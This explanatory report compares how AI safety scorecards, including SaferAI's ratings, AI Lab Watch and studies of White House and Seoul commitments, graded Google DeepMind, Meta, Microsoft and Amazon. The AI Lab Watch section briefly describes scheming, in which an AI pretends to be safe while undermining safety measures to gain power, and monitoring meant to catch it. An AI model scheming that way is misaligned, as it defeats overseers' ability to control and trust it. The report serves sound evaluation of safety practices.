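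**Amazon** scored 74 percent for its security measures, the highest mark any company received for a group of safeguards. Its framework covers them in nearly three pages, which name encryption standards and describe the use of formal methods, or mathematical proofs that a system works as intended. The security criteria count for only 4.4 percent of the total score but supply almost a fifth of Amazon's points. The measures are meant to prevent the theft of model weights, so they are irrelevant to a model such as Ergo, whose weights Amazon has given away.

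Amazon scored 8 percent for monitoring. It did not commit to a testing schedule or explain how it would account for improvements made after training. Its framework does require Amazon to notify the senior vice president in charge of the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers if a model crosses a threshold. Amazon scored 75 percent for its plans to share information about threats with governments and other developers, and zero for encouraging staff to raise concerns.

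All four companies were weak on pause commitments. Meta scored 50 percent, Microsoft and Amazon 25 percent, and Google DeepMind 10 percent. METR lists conditions for halting development as a common element of frameworks, but SaferAI gave eight of the twelve companies 25 percent or less. For full marks, a company must also explain how it would stop before the risk became unacceptable and how it would withdraw a model already in use.

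### Competitor clauses

Meta also limited its promise to stop development to models that would "uniquely enable" one of the disasters on its list. The promise might therefore not apply if a rival's model already made the same disaster possible.

Google DeepMind's framework ties decisions to rivals more directly. According to SaferAI, version 3.0 allows the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk compared with competitors' models. A competitor clause lets a company relax a safeguard because rivals do not apply it. The Anthropic policy that SaferAI graded had a particularly clear one, which said that if another developer had an equally dangerous model without equivalent protections, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". SaferAI found a similar clause in OpenAI's framework. It gives no example from Microsoft or Amazon, though that does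 not prove they have none.

These clauses rely on the difference between absolute risk, which is the total risk, and marginal risk, which is how much something raises the risk above a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organization GovAI, explains the distinction. It says that marginal risk is generally easier to measure, but that the result depends on the baseline. For example, a company might compare its model with what people can do without AI, or with models that are already available.

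Suppose one company releases a model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. A second company with an equally capable model can argue that releasing it adds almost no marginal risk, because anyone who wants that help can already get it. A third can then say the same. Each may be right about its own model, but the absolute risk remains high. If the first company later fixes its safeguards, the other two models will still be available.

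Companies have a reasonable argument for such clauses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has pointed out that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. Customers might move to the less careful company, and the world would be no safer. Under Anthropic's clause, if the company lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and make the case for government regulation. SaferAI suggests that companies may need to coordinate, since none can solve this problem alone.

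SaferAI marked Google DeepMind down for its competitor clause, but this barely affected its total score. The deduction fell on a risk tolerance criterion worth 2.3 percent of the total. Google DeepMind received 10 percent on that criterion, and a perfect mark would have raised its total by only about two points. Readers who consider competitor clauses a serious flaw won't see that concern reflected in the overall percentages.

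### What companies could copy from each other

SaferAI also calculated what an imaginary company would score if it adopted the best provision from any framework for each criterion. This score, which SaferAI calls the peer ceiling, was 54 percent, three times the median. SaferAI takes this as a sign that low scores may result from companies' choices, since on most subjects at least one company had already made a stronger written commitment.

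The gap between the median and the ceiling is widest in governance, at 55 points, and narrowest in risk analysis, at 22. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, which AI companies can copy. There may be no comparable example to follow for measuring an AI model's risk and deciding how much is acceptable. SaferAI therefore suspects that companies have neglected good existing governance practices, but that good methods of risk analysis may still need to be invented.

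The same calculation for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon alone gives about 39 percent, which is higher than Anthropic's score and about twice as high as any of the four companies' own scores. The four could reach it by borrowing from each other's existing frameworks. For example, Microsoft could adopt Meta's threat scenarios, and Meta could adopt Amazon's security measures.

On governance, however, a company that combined the best provisions of all four would score only about 39 percent, roughly half the peer ceiling of 75 percent. The strongest examples come from other companies. OpenAI and Naver describe board committees that oversee decisions about risk, Anthropic has a trust outside its board that reviews important decisions, and the Abu Dhabi company G42 has a management committee dedicated to AI risk.

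It is less certain that a real company could reach the ceiling. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from outside the five companies that SaferAI considers the most advanced. A company with less capable models may find it easy to promise strict measures that it doesn't expect to need soon. A provision that works at one company may also fail at another.

### How easily the order changes

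Other scorecards put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, and SaferAI's figures would too after a modest change in the weights. The next table shows the results when one dimension counts twice as much as each of the others. The results are based on SaferAI's published dimension scores, which are rounded, so very small differences mean little.

| Dimension with double weight | Meta | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Amazon |
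|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 20.5 | 18.3 | 17.8 |
| Risk identification | 21.6 | 20.8 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 22.4 | 20.6 | 17.2 | 17.4 |
| Risk treatment | 21.0 | 21.8 | 20.2 | 18.8 |
| Risk governance | 20.0 | 18.8 | 19.6 | 18.4 |

Doubling the weight of risk treatment puts Google DeepMind first. Doubling the weight of governance instead moves Microsoft past Google DeepMind and within half a point of Meta. Microsoft would lead if governance made up more than about 42 percent of the total. That share is high, but someone who thinks good decision-making matters more than good paperwork about particular risks could defend it.

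Meta's lead over Google DeepMind comes entirely from governance, where Meta scores 15 percent and Google DeepMind 12 percent, both below the median. Each company's published scores in the other three dimensions add up to 70.

A single different judgment could also have reversed their order. SaferAI gave Meta 50 percent for its commitment to halt development. The next mark down, 25 percent, would have lowered Meta's total by 0.8 points, more than its lead of about 0.7 points, as calculated from the individual criteria. SaferAI says the boundary between 25 and 50 percent is not always sharp, and it had reservations about Meta's wording.

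The published table also appears to contain an error. Naver scores 15 percent for key risk indicators, but none of its three marks in that group is above 10 percent, and a weighted average cannot exceed its highest component. Other companies' scores for the group do not match their components either. Recalculating them with the stated weights reduces Meta's overall lead over Google DeepMind to about half a point. SaferAI may have applied a rule it did not explain, but the difference between the two companies is too small to matter either way.

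OpenAI's lead over all four companies is much more secure. It scored higher than each of them in every dimension, so reweighting the dimensions could not put any of them ahead.

### What the 2026 revisions could change

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which uses SaferAI's criteria for one of its own domains, noted that Google DeepMind, Meta and others had published fuller frameworks since SaferAI scored them. The figures on SaferAI's ratings site, now called a "Tracker", may differ from those in the December study.

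Some of the revisions address particular criticisms. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 25 percent for its capability thresholds because most risks had only a single critical level. The lower warning levels in version 3.1 address this criticism. Microsoft scored 25 percent for its coverage of known risks before it began tracking loss of control and harmful manipulation.

Microsoft's wider coverage could move it slightly ahead of Google DeepMind's December score. If Microsoft received the same 75 percent as Google DeepMind on that criterion and its other marks stayed the same, its total would rise by 2.5 points to nearly 21 percent. Of the four scores, only Amazon's 18 percent still seems to apply to the current text of the company's framework.

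### Objections and SaferAI's replies

Critics can object that SaferAI grades promises rather than behavior. News coverage has sometimes blurred the two. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) correctly explained that SaferAI had reviewed the companies' frameworks, but its headline was about their practices. SaferAI's own scale makes this confusion more likely because it describes a perfect mark with the words "Implementation is exemplary", although the scorers did not check whether the companies had implemented their frameworks.

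SaferAI acknowledges that its scores can underrate a careful company with a short framework and overrate one that breaks its promises. It gives the example of xAI, which committed to sharing its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card. Public ratings could also encourage companies to make impressive commitments mainly for their reputation.

SaferAI replies that it asks only about practices that companies should describe in public. A framework that omits them, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management, whatever the company does in private. This is a good defense of the score as a grade for a document, but not as a measure of safety. SaferAI agrees that outsiders would need independent audits to tell a careful company from a careless one.

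California's requirement that large developers comply with their own frameworks may complicate the comparison. It should make the commitments more reliable, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may", which would lower the company's SaferAI score. SaferAI accepts that detailed promises can create legal liability and considers this part of a framework's purpose.

Another weakness is that a company can satisfy the criteria with badly designed measures. It might define a capability threshold clearly but set it so high that a dangerous model would never reach it before release. It might hire outside auditors who lack the necessary expertise or independence. SaferAI concedes that its method would miss both problems and says finding them would require internal documents and data on how well the safeguards work.

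Amazon's 74 percent on security shows that it described its protections in unusual detail, but not that they would stop a capable thief. A company with equally good security could have scored 10 percent if it had described that security in only a paragraph.

SaferAI's standard is also open to dispute. SaferAI based its criteria on aviation and nuclear power, which developed their methods over decades, while the oldest frameworks for advanced AI date from 2023. SaferAI says it chose an aspirational standard that no AI company currently meets to show how far they are from what people would expect of other dangerous industries. It also says low scores may be natural in such a young field.

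This objection is strongest against the criteria on risk analysis. None of the twelve companies received any marks for expressing its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity, and it is not clear that anyone yet knows how to do this well for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which SaferAI published in September 2026, draws on a review of five research traditions and a workshop with 22 experts, and sets out an agenda of open questions. A company that scores badly on these criteria may be failing to do something that specialists are still working out.

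The same excuse does not apply to governance. Google's parent company and Meta are large public corporations that almost certainly employ internal auditors. Google DeepMind scored 10 percent for internal audit and Meta scored zero, probably because their frameworks gave those auditors no clear role in AI safety. SaferAI suggests that companies may not have applied their existing governance experience to AI, or may not have described it. Either problem would be fairly easy to fix.

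SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, because it helped write G42's framework. G42 came third with 24 percent, ahead of all four companies, and received 90 percent for its risk committee, its external audits and its protection of staff who report problems. SaferAI discloses in the study that it helped G42, and it publishes its reasons for G42's marks, as it does for every company. It does not say that the people who worked with G42 stayed out of the scoring.

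Even without deliberate favoritism, a framework written with SaferAI's help would naturally contain what SaferAI looks for. G42's score is therefore poor evidence that it manages risk better than Meta or Google DeepMind. The conflict of interest makes little difference to the four companies' results, because SaferAI scored each of them separately. Without G42, the median would still be 18 percent and the peer ceiling would fall by only about 1.5 points.

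## AI Lab Watch, a scorecard kept by one researcher

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher worried that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, ran the scorecard AI Lab Watch by himself from April 2024 to September 2025. In July 2025 he gave Google DeepMind 21 percent, Meta 5 percent and Microsoft 3 percent. He did not rate Amazon. He no longer maintains the site, so these scores don't describe the companies today.

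### Launch, rebuild and end

In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) described the project as "unincorporated, unfunded" and "just me". He had collected actions that frontier developers could take to improve safety and checked some of them against the list. He called the site a beta and asked readers for corrections and better criteria. He also wanted to find an institution that would take in the project.

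He had originally hoped to attract public attention, but by the launch he no longer expected to. In the comments on *Introducing AI Lab Watch* on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement, he wrote that a more prominent scorecard would need criteria that appealed to more people, the backing of a credible organization, and recognized experts to do the scoring. He expected someone else to produce one soon. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both published their first ratings later that year, and the institute's ratings have all three features to some degree.

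In May 2025 Stein-Perlman replaced the scorecard with a new one. He rewrote the content from scratch, according to his newsletter post *I made a new safety scorecard*, so any difference between a company's 2024 and 2025 scores could come from the new questions. Readers could click on a company, a category or a single score for details. He started a second site about the tests companies run for dangerous capabilities, because he knew of almost no other analysis of those tests.

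The newsletter directory Reletter lists 20 issues of Stein-Perlman's newsletter, the last from September 2025. He has since moved to research on priorities for donors who focus on the long-term future. In 2026, the AI Safety Index still drew on his list of published safety research.

### What a company should do before the danger arrives

Stein-Perlman first asked what a company building very powerful AI should do to avert a catastrophe, then scored what each company had done. He set out many of his answers in *What AI companies should do*, an October 2024 post. He thought these measures were important enough for a responsible company to take even if its rivals did not and it lost some ground. He called the ideas rough and mostly did not argue for them in the post.

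Stein-Perlman applied this approach to security. He reasoned that if an AI system can greatly speed up AI research, anyone who steals it can use it to build still more powerful systems, so the company must be able to keep out even the most capable governments. Protection that strong would be very costly, and he did not think companies needed it yet. He wanted them to be able to introduce it quickly, for example within three months, without stopping their research. He thought such AI might appear as early as 2027. Data centers might need physical changes first, so companies had to start preparing well before then.

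A company could therefore protect its current models well and still score badly for security. The scorecard takes a similar approach to scheming, in which an AI system pretends to be safe while undermining safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to have monitoring that would work even on a scheming model, and to have it ready before any model could plausibly scheme.

The version of AI Lab Watch dated July 13, 2025 had seven categories:

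| Category | Weight | What a company should do | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | Test models for dangerous capabilities and prepare to check how they behave when the stakes are high | 29% | 1% | 1% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | Prepare for models that scheme, especially when the company uses them internally | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | Publish research on extreme risks and help outside researchers | 56% | 28% | 15% |
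| Misuse prevention | 12% | Prepare to stop catastrophic misuse of models that customers reach through the company's servers | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | Prepare to protect model weights and code from the most capable attackers | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | Tell others about incidents, risks and capabilities | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | Plan for dangerous capabilities arriving soon and safety proving difficult | 26% | 0% | 1% |
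| **Overall** | **100%** | | **21%** | **5%** | **3%** |

Stein-Perlman based the weights on how much each category currently mattered for safety and how much his criteria could reveal about it. A vital category could therefore get a low weight if outsiders could learn little about it.

### Where Microsoft's 3 percent came from

Microsoft scored zero in three categories. Multiplying its other four scores by their weights gives the total:

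(0.27 × 1) + (0.21 × 2) + (0.14 × 15) + (0.06 × 1) = 0.27 + 0.42 + 2.10 + 0.06 = 2.85

Microsoft got 2.10 of its 2.85 points, or about 74 percent, for supporting safety research. Its score therefore depended mostly on what it did for the wider research field, and very little on how it handled its own models. Meta got an even larger share of its points, 85 percent, from the research category. Without that category, both companies would have scored below 1 percent and Google DeepMind about 15 percent.

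Microsoft's next largest contribution comes from its 2 percent for scheming, but readers can learn almost nothing about the company from that score because five of the seven companies on the scorecard received the same one.

The ranking of the three companies hardly depends on how the categories are weighted. Google DeepMind scored higher than the other two in every category, and Meta would have stayed ahead of Microsoft unless planning had counted for more than 13 times as much as research.

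Scores were low across the industry. Anthropic came first with 27 percent, and a company that matched the best score in every category would have reached only 29 percent. Scheming, misuse and security together made up 45 percent of the total score, and no company scored above 12 percent in any of them. Google DeepMind had the highest security score, at 5 percent.

In a June 2025 issue of the newsletter *AI Lab Watch*, excerpted by Reletter, Stein-Perlman wrote that the companies' published policies planned for only the third or fourth of five security levels for powerful AI, which he considered very inadequate. In another issue that month, he argued that companies' reports on their tests for dangerous capabilities mostly failed to support their claims.

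These scores are best understood as estimates of how far the companies were from being ready for much more powerful AI. Someone who expected such AI to be decades away could accept every score without being alarmed.

### Numbers their author did not trust

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site displayed so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute. He knew of no good way to make them less prominent while keeping their value.

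One of the site's designers, who posts as habryka, defended the scores because they let readers faced with a huge amount of prose go straight to the categories where companies differed most or where a score was unusually high or low. This is a good reason to score individual categories, but a much weaker one for combining those scores into an overall percentage.

Another reader, Anders Lindström, thought it silly to score companies based on guesswork and asked what 100, 50 or 37 percent would mean. A perfect score presumably means that a company has done everything on the list. A score of 50 percent is harder to interpret, because two companies could reach it by doing entirely different things, and one company's practices might prevent far more harm than the other's.

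Stein-Perlman warned on the site that the marks and weights were "largely judgment calls" and that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers". Citing only Microsoft's score of 3 percent therefore leaves out the written assessments, which he trusted more.

### Whether the first version penalized open models

When the site launched in 2024, one critic objected that it seemed to mark companies down for releasing model weights, even though such releases were not clearly harmful at the time. Another reader, who had commented on the project before its launch, initially disagreed with the critic but later agreed.

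Some of the criteria conflicted. One allowed a company to release weights if it had named a specific test result that would make it stop, but others in the same category required safeguards that don't work for open models, such as checking customers' identities. So a company could assess a low-risk model carefully, release its weights and still lose marks.

Stein-Perlman agreed that this was a flaw, though he didn't think fixing it would change any company's score. He suggested giving credit to a company that had not yet introduced a safeguard if it could do so and had set a reasonable risk threshold for using it.

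The 2025 scorecard was closer to this idea. Its misuse category covered companies' preparations for the time when their models could enable catastrophic harm. *What AI companies should do* also limits its advice against releasing weights to models that might have dangerous capabilities. By that standard, whether Meta was right to release a particular model depends on how dangerous the model was. Meta scored 1 percent for its work on assessing that danger.

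### Actions and incentives

Some readers of *Introducing AI Lab Watch* thought the site underrated Google's security, since Google had much more experience protecting valuable data than OpenAI or Anthropic. Stein-Perlman shared this impression but could not find objective criteria, based on public information, that would reflect it. He asked for suggestions, and one reader said that Google consistently used physical security keys, which some other companies did not.

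A broader objection was that a company's incentives might matter more than any list of its actions. The first version of the scorecard ranked OpenAI and Anthropic as the least bad companies, but both depended heavily on AI for their success, while Google had many other sources of income. Google DeepMind's employees held stock in Google's parent company, so their earnings would vary mostly with its other businesses, at least in the short term, and they might have less to lose from delaying a dangerous model.

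By the same reasoning, Microsoft and Amazon might deserve more credit than their safety measures alone would suggest. Meta is harder to judge. The reader who raised the objection mentioned claims that Meta was trying to turn language models into a cheap commodity, which would hurt rivals that sold them. That strategy could give Meta a reason to release models widely even though it did not depend on them for income.

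OpenAI's best-known safety pledge shows why a list of actions can mislead. In 2023 OpenAI promised a team working on the control of superintelligent AI a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July of that year, spread over four years. One reader called this a huge commitment that the scorecard had missed. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the pledge didn't cover computing power secured later, so it might amount to little by 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team soon after this exchange.

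Incentives alone are not a reliable guide either. A diversified company can afford to be careful, but it may also have less reason to invest in safety research or build expertise in severe risks. Microsoft scored 1 percent for risk assessment, which suggests that its other income had not led it to do much that Stein-Perlman could see. His scorecard is more useful for checking whether good incentives have produced results than for predicting what a company will do under pressure.

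The 2025 version had no category for incentives or corporate structure. In his October 2024 list, Stein-Perlman had put internal governance among the less important or more speculative measures. He tracked lobbying on a separate page, outside the seven categories. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), one of his last posts for the project, describes Google's and Meta's positions on several bills. He wrote that Amazon and Microsoft also lobbied against regulation but that he had "less to say" about them.

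### What one person's judgment adds and loses

A single grader could more easily apply the same standard to every company. In the AI Safety Index, one domain may get lower marks than another because its reviewers were stricter. Stein-Perlman could also rebuild the whole scorecard when he became dissatisfied with it, without needing a panel to agree. Readers knew who had made each judgment and could challenge him directly, as they did in the forums.

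The disadvantage is that no second person scored the same evidence, so inter-rater reliability can't be measured. If one member of a panel is too harsh on a company, the others can soften the effect, but Stein-Perlman's mistakes affected the score with no other ratings to offset them.

He also chose the questions, the weights and the marks, so his view of the main dangers could affect the result. The critic who complained about open models also thought the first version focused too much on AI escaping human control and counted some research on the problem more than once. In the 2025 version, scheming still carried almost twice the weight of misuse. Someone more worried about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons might reverse those weights, but Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft would stay in the same order.

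The same critic found the project too quirky to put social pressure on companies, and another reader complained that the site did not give its author's credentials. Stein-Perlman had recognized at the launch that an organization with well-known experts would have more influence. AI Lab Watch stopped being updated when he left for other work, but an organization could have replaced him.

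## Scorecards of promises made to governments

Stein-Perlman, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute chose their own standards, so a company with a bad grade can reply that it never agreed to them. Other raters have taken their standards from governments, or from promises the companies made to governments.

### Company statements for the 2023 British summit

On October 27, 2023, a few days before its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the British government published 42 practices it thought frontier developers should follow. At its request, six companies published their own safety policies the same day. In a rapid review for the Leverhulme Centre, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with the practices. Stein-Perlman, a co-author, launched AI Lab Watch six months later.

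For each practice, the 15 scorers gave a company two points if its policy met the practice, one if it might meet it and zero if it did not. Google DeepMind and Microsoft each got 75 percent of the 84 available points, Amazon 58 percent and Meta 48 percent. Anthropic came first with 82 percent.

Google DeepMind lost points mainly because it had not yet published a policy for managing risks as its models became more capable. On this, Microsoft only referred to a policy that OpenAI was still writing. Amazon's short statement was strong on the physical security of data centers but did not mention model cards or commit to outside audits. Meta did worst on protecting model weights and preventing misuse, both of which are hard for a company that releases its weights publicly.

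The companies had not promised to follow the 42 practices, so a low score did not mean a company had broken a promise. All six met the practice of doing research to advance AI safety, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected its wording was too broad. Vague wording caused more trouble for the researchers who later scored a set of promises to the White House.

### Thirty questions about eight promises

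In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary promises to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple in July 2024. The promises included red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find weaknesses), protecting model weights, and reporting publicly on what models can and can't do. Nobody set up a system to check whether the companies followed through.

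*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the promises into 30 indicators, each based on a passage from the original text. A company got one point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the passage described, and zero otherwise. The researchers ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it. They stopped collecting evidence on December 31, 2024.

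For indicators that concern a particular model, the researchers judged each company's flagship. They chose Gemini 1.0 for Google, Llama 3.3 for Meta, Phi-4 for Microsoft and Nova for Amazon. Gemini 1.0 was already a year old, and Google had released newer versions.

OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. The average was 53 percent. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were all well above it:

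| Promise | Points available | Google | Microsoft | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
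| Research on risks to society | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **30** | **23 (77%)** | **22 (73%)** | **20 (67%)** | **20 (67%)** |

Every indicator counts equally, so public reporting counts more than twice as much as the security of model weights. If each of the eight promises counted equally instead, Microsoft would lead Google by 74 percent to 72, and Meta would lead Amazon by 63 to 61.

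Google was the only one of the 16 companies to get full marks for research on risks to society, partly because its trust and safety team reviews products before launch. Only Google and the start-up Inflection showed that such a team had real authority. Google lost a point on red-teaming because its tests did not cover what a model might do when connected to other systems and tools.

Microsoft did best of the four on securing model weights and on rewards for outsiders who find flaws. It was weaker on testing. It said it was building up outside red-teaming but did not make clear whether outsiders had tested its models, and its Phi-4 report had no results on chemical, biological or nuclear dangers.

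Amazon reported testing Nova for those dangers and described its tests for hate speech and political misinformation. It lost a point on outside red-teaming because the researchers found "no relevant evidence" of it. Yet they explained another of Amazon's scores by saying that the company had reported using external red-teaming but had not given the results. The rubric requires a description of what the outside testers did, and Amazon's report may have had too little detail to meet it. With that point, Amazon would have moved ahead of Meta.

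Meta scored zero only on weight security. It had said it intended to detect insider threats, meaning employees who might steal or leak its models, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it had done so.

### Who gets points for promises that don't apply

The promise about weights covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights, but anyone could download Llama 3.3's, so Meta could argue that it had little left to protect. The researchers applied similar reasoning to other companies. They gave Palantir all three points for weight security because, as far as they knew, it did not build frontier models. Companies whose flagship models produced no sound or images automatically received full points for marking such content.

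If Meta had been treated the same way as Palantir, it would have tied with Google at 77 percent. Its zero is harsh but defensible. Meta has a weaker case than Palantir because it builds frontier models and has to guard the weights of each one until it releases them.

Weight security had the lowest average of the eight promises. The study reports an average of 23 percent with Palantir's automatic points and 17 percent if Palantir scores zero.

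### From a promise to a point

The companies promised to limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". Wang and colleagues made this one of their three indicators for weight security. To meet it, a company had to restrict access to staff who needed it for their role, and the restriction had to apply specifically to model weights, not just to data or code.

Two of the four researchers then scored each company independently, giving a source and a quotation for each decision. If they disagreed, all four discussed the case and settled on a score.

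Microsoft passed because it had described strong controls on access to its AI technology and said it logged requests for access. Google passed because it limited access to staff with a business need. Amazon failed because the researchers found no relevant evidence. Meta also failed, but the published explanation repeats the one for the indicator on insider threats word for word, so it doesn't explain this score.

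Google's point for weight security is questionable. The cited source appears to be a general document on how Google protects its production services. Cohere similarly stated that only employees who needed access for their role could reach its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools, but it got no point because protecting infrastructure is not the same as protecting weights. Under the same standard, Google's score for weight security would have dropped to zero and its total to 73 percent, level with Microsoft.

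The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6 percent. Companies earned about half of the available points, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The scorers' agreement was therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect, though Wang and colleagues call it substantial.

The researchers disagreed on an average of about seven of the 30 indicators per company, and Google's and Microsoft's scores differ by only one indicator. Discussing the disagreements probably corrected some mistakes, but it can't show whether a different team would have reached the same final scores. Still, the researchers reported more about inter-rater reliability than the AI Safety Index, SaferAI or AI Lab Watch has. They also published the reason for every score, so readers can find the problems with Google's and Amazon's scores.

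### Why Forum members and early signatories scored higher

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored highest. They averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies.

A small part of this gap comes from the rubric. Companies earned two points through membership alone, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Without those two indicators, the gap would shrink from 34 percentage points to about 30.

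The Forum may also help its members keep their promises, and it publishes technical reports on safety practices partly for that purpose. But its members already differed from the other companies. The Forum is for developers of frontier models, and the White House promises were mostly about the problems of building such models. Adobe and Salesforce signed the same text, although AI models are a much smaller part of their business.

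Amazon and Meta joined the Forum only in May 2024, seven months before Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence, and some of the documents that earned the two companies points predate their membership. The researchers scored each company once, so their results can't show whether membership improves conduct. That would require scoring companies before and after they joined and comparing them with similar companies that stayed out.

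Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. The researchers doubt that two extra months made much difference, since both groups had more than 15 months to act. They suspect the promises already suited the first group's businesses better. The July text named existing models from several of those companies, including Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan, to show how powerful a future model had to be for the promises to apply.

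The effect of signing early is also hard to separate from that of Forum membership in this study, because six of the seven early signatories were Forum members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, below the average for the September group. One company isn't enough to show whether signing early makes companies behave better, but Inflection's score doesn't suggest that it does.

### Trackers of the Seoul promises

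The Seoul commitments were simpler for outsiders to check, because they could see whether a company had published a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the companies that have published one, without grading them. All four companies are on the list. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

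The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, applied a stricter test in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It checked whether each of the 16 original signatories had fulfilled every part of the promise and graded them. Ten had not, six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

Its announcement of the results, dated February 19, 2025, says different things about each of the four:

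- **Meta** was among the ten companies that had not fulfilled every part of the promise.
- **Microsoft** had vague risk thresholds, a fault that the Midas Project found in every company's policy.
- **Google** received credit for addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that act on their own and AI systems that deceive their developers.
- **Amazon** does not appear in the announcement.

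*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, summarized the tracker as showing that six companies had fully met their commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. No company received more than a B-, including those that had fully met their commitments. The Midas Project judged the quality of the policies as well as whether they existed, which makes its tracker more like SaferAI's study.

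Those two questions are hard to separate because a framework can contain exceptions that weaken the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised security measures only as far as they were "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google wrote in its framework that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Both companies would pass if a grader checked only for publication, but they might fail under a strict reading of the Seoul promise.

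The tracker's verdicts also predate the revised frameworks, and Axios reported in July 2026 that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments.

### What happens when a promise is vague

A scorecard based on promises can reward companies for promising little. The Seoul signatories set their own risk thresholds, and it is harder to show that a company has crossed a vague threshold than a precise one, such as a specific test score. A company that doesn't sign isn't scored at all, as with xAI in the White House study.

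All 16 companies in that study signed essentially the same text, so none gained an advantage by choosing softer words. But the text was vague, and the scorers had to decide what each promise meant. For example, the companies promised to protect children without saying how. Meta got the point for working with two child protection organizations, although end-to-end encryption prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation on its platforms. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that worked against it.

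The scoring was much stricter for an equally vague promise to empower trust and safety teams. To pass, a company needed evidence that it had a team with that name and had given it enough resources or authority. Only two companies passed. Microsoft's responsible AI council did not count.

The researchers reply that they looked for the minimum a company should do to be publicly accountable, since the White House had not said what would be enough. They also accept much of the criticism. They question whether such general promises mean anything and recommend that governments set a specific goal for each promise and say what evidence would show that a company had met it.

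The promises may not have covered every model in the study. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then available. Microsoft lost two points for omissions in its reporting on Phi-4, a small model that may not have qualified. Wang and colleagues chose flagship models because the September version refers to each company's most advanced model and the July version names several flagships. That makes the companies easier to compare, but it may hold some early signatories to more than they promised.

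### Promises kept in private

Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and still score zero on them. This is most likely for security, where a company has good reason not to describe its defenses in detail.

To earn a point for sharing information with the government, a company had to share something that was not public and leave public evidence that it had done so. OpenAI and Anthropic qualified because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. If Google had privately briefed officials about a dangerous capability, it would not have earned a point.

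Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing any evidence. They still consider it fair to judge companies on public documents, because the companies made the promises publicly and have said they support transparency. They also point out that each of the three indicators for weight security was met by at least one company. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had a program for insider risks. Other companies could probably disclose as much without making their model weights easier to steal.

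Even so, a zero is not evidence of a broken promise. Meta may have protected its unreleased models without publishing the details.

In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. Its findings largely matched the study's, with more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of information sharing. But the answers were self-reported, and Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with what companies had published about their own compliance. Meta, for example, said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models. The researchers counted that as public reporting, because they gave points for information sharing only when a company shared more than it made public.

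A point doesn't prove that a promise changed what a company did. Two of Meta's 20 points, for a climate research partnership and a free course on AI, rest on documents from 2022, the year before it signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they did to keep a promise six months after making it. These reports could also separate new measures from those a company would have taken anyway.

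## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

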